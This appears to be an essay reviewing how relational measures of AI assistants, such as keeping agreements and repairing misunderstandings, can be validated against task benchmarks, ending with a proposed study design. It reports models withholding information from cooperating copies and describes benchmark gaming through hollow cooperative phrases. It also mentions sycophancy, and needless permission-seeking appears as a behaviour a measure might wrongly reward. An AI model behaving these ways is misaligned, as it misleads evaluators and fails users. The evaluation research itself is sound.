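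The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. This suggests that a single index misses some differences between models that show up in several kinds of benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. A relational test could improve predictions in the same way without measuring cooperation. Zhu predicted one benchmark from others, but a relational measure needs to predict something outside the tests.

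### Too few independent models

Researchers can recruit hundreds of people for a study, but there aren't hundreds of unrelated leading models to test. Several versions from one developer may share training data and methods, so 20 models from five developers provide less evidence than 20 developed separately. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly. A correlation found in last year's models may not hold for this year's.

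In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten copies of the same model. Each copy held information that others needed for their tasks and lost nothing by sharing it. They instructed every copy to maximize the group's total revenue, but some models often failed to share. The sample was small, so the study can establish only a little.

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between general capability and the group's performance across eight models. They conclude that capability didn't predict cooperation, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. They measured capability by votes on Chatbot Arena, which may partly reflect likeability.

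The two experiments are more informative because they don't depend on comparing many models. In one, software made all the requests and the models only had to share information. In the other, software answered every request and the models only had to make requests and finish their tasks.

| Tasks completed, as a share of the ideal | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
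| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |

o3 performed almost perfectly when it didn't have to share information, so its low score under normal conditions came mainly from withholding or delaying information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was poor at asking for it and at finishing tasks. Both models would have looked weak on an overall score, although they needed different fixes.

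The o3-mini result is harder to explain. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests automatically, which should have made its work easier. In normal play, it had sent useful information at a rate equal to 95% of the requests it received. The automated requests seem to have changed how it behaved, so the experiment didn't cleanly isolate its willingness to cooperate. These models date from 2025, but evaluators could use the same design with newer ones.

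### Scores that belong to a pair

A task score describes a system, but a relational score describes a system working with someone. Evaluators can divide it into parts:

score = average + system + person + pair + occasion

The person part reflects, for example, how clearly someone gives instructions to any assistant. The pair part is how much better or worse a particular person and system do together than their separate averages would predict. The occasion part covers whatever changes from one session to the next.

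Suppose these four parts account for 10%, 40%, 20% and 30% of the variance. If one person tries each system once, differences between the systems' scores will mostly reflect how well each system suits that person and how each session happened to go. If 30 people each try every system, the average scores have a reliability of about 0.86. If a separate group of 30 people tries each system, the reliability is about 0.77, because some groups will happen to contain better partners.

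The part of a score that is specific to a pair would be a nuisance in a task benchmark, but it may be what evaluators want to know from a relational measure, because it can include how the partners adapt to each other. Evaluators can't separate this part from the effects of the particular occasion using a single session, so each pair has to meet more than once.

### Roles, cultures and outcomes

A correlation calculated across different roles can also mislead. Asking the user questions might help students learn but slow down office workers. If an evaluator pooled the two groups, the benefits and harms could cancel out, and a useful measure would appear to predict nothing. Petrova and Burden note that their scenarios are in English and reflect mostly Western norms, so the single component they found might not appear in other languages or cultures.

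The parts of a relational score don't all have to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. The signs need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. An assistant's overall relational score might similarly combine how well it keeps agreements and how well it repairs misunderstandings, even if systems that are good at one are often bad at the other. Low correlations would then be a reason to report the parts separately, but not to discard them.

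A relational measure can seem useful or not depending on which outcome it is compared with. Scores for following instructions might predict how quickly a trainee translator finishes her work but not how much she learns. Petrova and Burden haven't yet compared their scores with outcomes in everyday use, but they suggest using incident reports and user complaints. Complaints are a poor guide to sycophancy, though, because people seldom complain about flattery.

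### When developers train towards the measure

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies criticizing AI benchmarks and finds that gaming is a recurring concern. Relational tests give developers another way to game scores, because a judge may reward words that only sound cooperative. For example, an assistant could learn to begin every reply with "As we agreed" without checking what was agreed.

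If a developer trained its weaker models to use phrases that the relational measure rewards, their relational scores would rise without any change in their task scores. The correlation between the two would fall, and an evaluator who looked only at discriminant validity might think the measure had improved when it had become less useful. Evaluators therefore need to keep some scenarios secret and check regularly whether the relational score still predicts an outcome that the training didn't reward.

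### Whether task scores are the right comparison

Most of these checks rely on the task score being sound, but it may not be well validated either. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Mondal and Bhardwaj point to coding assistants that score highly on tests of whether a program works but produce security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions.

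A relational score isn't necessarily good because it differs from a poor task score, and if the two agree, they may share the same faults. It is fairer to compare them by how well each predicts the same outcome. In ChatBench, for instance, a model's solo accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how well people using the model would answer it. But the task score may be all that matters to someone who only wants a finished spreadsheet.

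Sometimes no outcome can settle a disagreement between evaluators, such as one about how much an assistant should defer to its user. For these cases, Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose borrowing methods from stated-preference economics, which asks people how they would vote on hypothetical policies, such as a tax to clean up rivers. Clean rivers have no market price to check the answers against, so economists examine whether the answers respond sensibly to changes in the question.

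The table adapts Alexander and Kling's list of concepts to relational measures.

| Concept | Question for a test of keeping agreements |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the scenario contain a clear agreement that the assistant could break? |
| Theoretical validity | Does the score fall when a breach becomes more serious, and stay the same when only the wording changes? |
| Convergent validity | Do a judge and a program that checks actions reach similar conclusions? |
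| Criterion validity | Does the assistant do what it says it would do? |
| Reliability | Is the score stable across repeated runs and new model versions? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling the user what they want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Does the assistant behave differently when it has reason to think the stakes are real? |

Theoretical validity is the most useful of these because it requires only that transcripts be ranked in the right order, not that each score be correct. Suppose two transcripts are identical except that the assistant breaks one agreement in the first, and breaks that agreement and another in the second. The second should not score higher than the first. People can accept this test even if they disagree about whether the first deserves a 4 or a 6.

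Alexander and Kling tested the approach by asking six models to advise a household how to vote on a water-quality policy. The models should have recommended the policy less often as the tax rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in all 600 runs of the first round, including those where a household earning $75,000 a year would pay $3,000 annually for five years. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded to price and passed every theoretical test the researchers could score.

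Yet these two models' willingness to pay was about four and six times the averages from a survey of people. A model can pass such tests with answers that are coherent but wrong. A relational measure could also be coherent and still reward the wrong behavior, such as asking permission for every trivial step.

### A study that could settle the question

None of the studies described so far combines several models, real partners, repeated sessions, two methods of measuring each construct and a later outcome. The following design would combine all five for assistants in small offices.

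The researchers choose 12 models from at least six developers, including some with similar task scores. They make two versions of each, one with notes from earlier sessions and one without. The notes change how well the assistant can keep agreements from one week to the next but should not change its score on self-contained tasks. The researchers then randomly assign 480 office workers in two countries to the versions, 20 to each, and keep the versions fixed throughout.

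Every participant first does one session with the same reference assistant, which gives a baseline for how well that person works with AI. They then do a half-hour job each week for ten weeks with their assigned version. Later jobs depend on agreements made in earlier ones.

The researchers measure two constructs, each in two ways:

- For keeping agreements, a program records the share of opportunities on which the assistant broke a rule, and people who don't know which version they are reading rate the transcripts.
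- For repair, the program counts the corrections that participants had to repeat, and the same readers rate how well the assistant dealt with misunderstandings.

Separate groups in each country decide in advance what counts as a breach. The readers also rate warmth, so the researchers can check for likeability. Each pair's task score is the share of weekly jobs completed correctly. The researchers use a second set of tasks to check whether adding any extra test would improve predictions, and they estimate reliability by comparing odd and even weeks.

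In week 14, participants have three hours to complete a larger project with the same assistant. Outside experts grade the result without seeing the transcripts. Before the study starts, the researchers commit to using this grade as the main outcome. Participants also do a short task without AI, because working well with the assistant might have reduced their own skill.

The study would take about 4,300 hours of participants' time. If a quarter of the pairs dropped out, 360 would remain, more than twice the 160 needed to detect a gain of 3.5 percentage points. The extra pairs would help offset some of the lost precision, since pairs using the same model aren't fully independent. Comparing everyone who had a version with notes against everyone who didn't would detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. To find out whether the results apply to new models, the researchers should fit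 their predictions on some developers' models and test them on the others'.

Several results would count against relational measures:

- After correction for measurement error, the relational and task scores have a correlation above 0.9, with a narrow interval. The relational score would then be close to a second task score.
- The readers' ratings of agreement-keeping follow their ratings of warmth more closely than they follow the program's record of breaches. The ratings would then mostly measure likeability.
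- Adding the relational scores predicts the project grades no better than adding the second set of tasks.
- Removing the notes lowers the relational scores but makes no difference to the project grades or to participants' own skill, and the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a worthwhile effect.

The last result would be the most awkward for supporters of relational measures, because the score would have reflected a real difference in the assistant's conduct that affected neither outcome. They could still argue that people deserve an assistant that keeps its word, but they couldn't justify the measure by its benefits for people's work.
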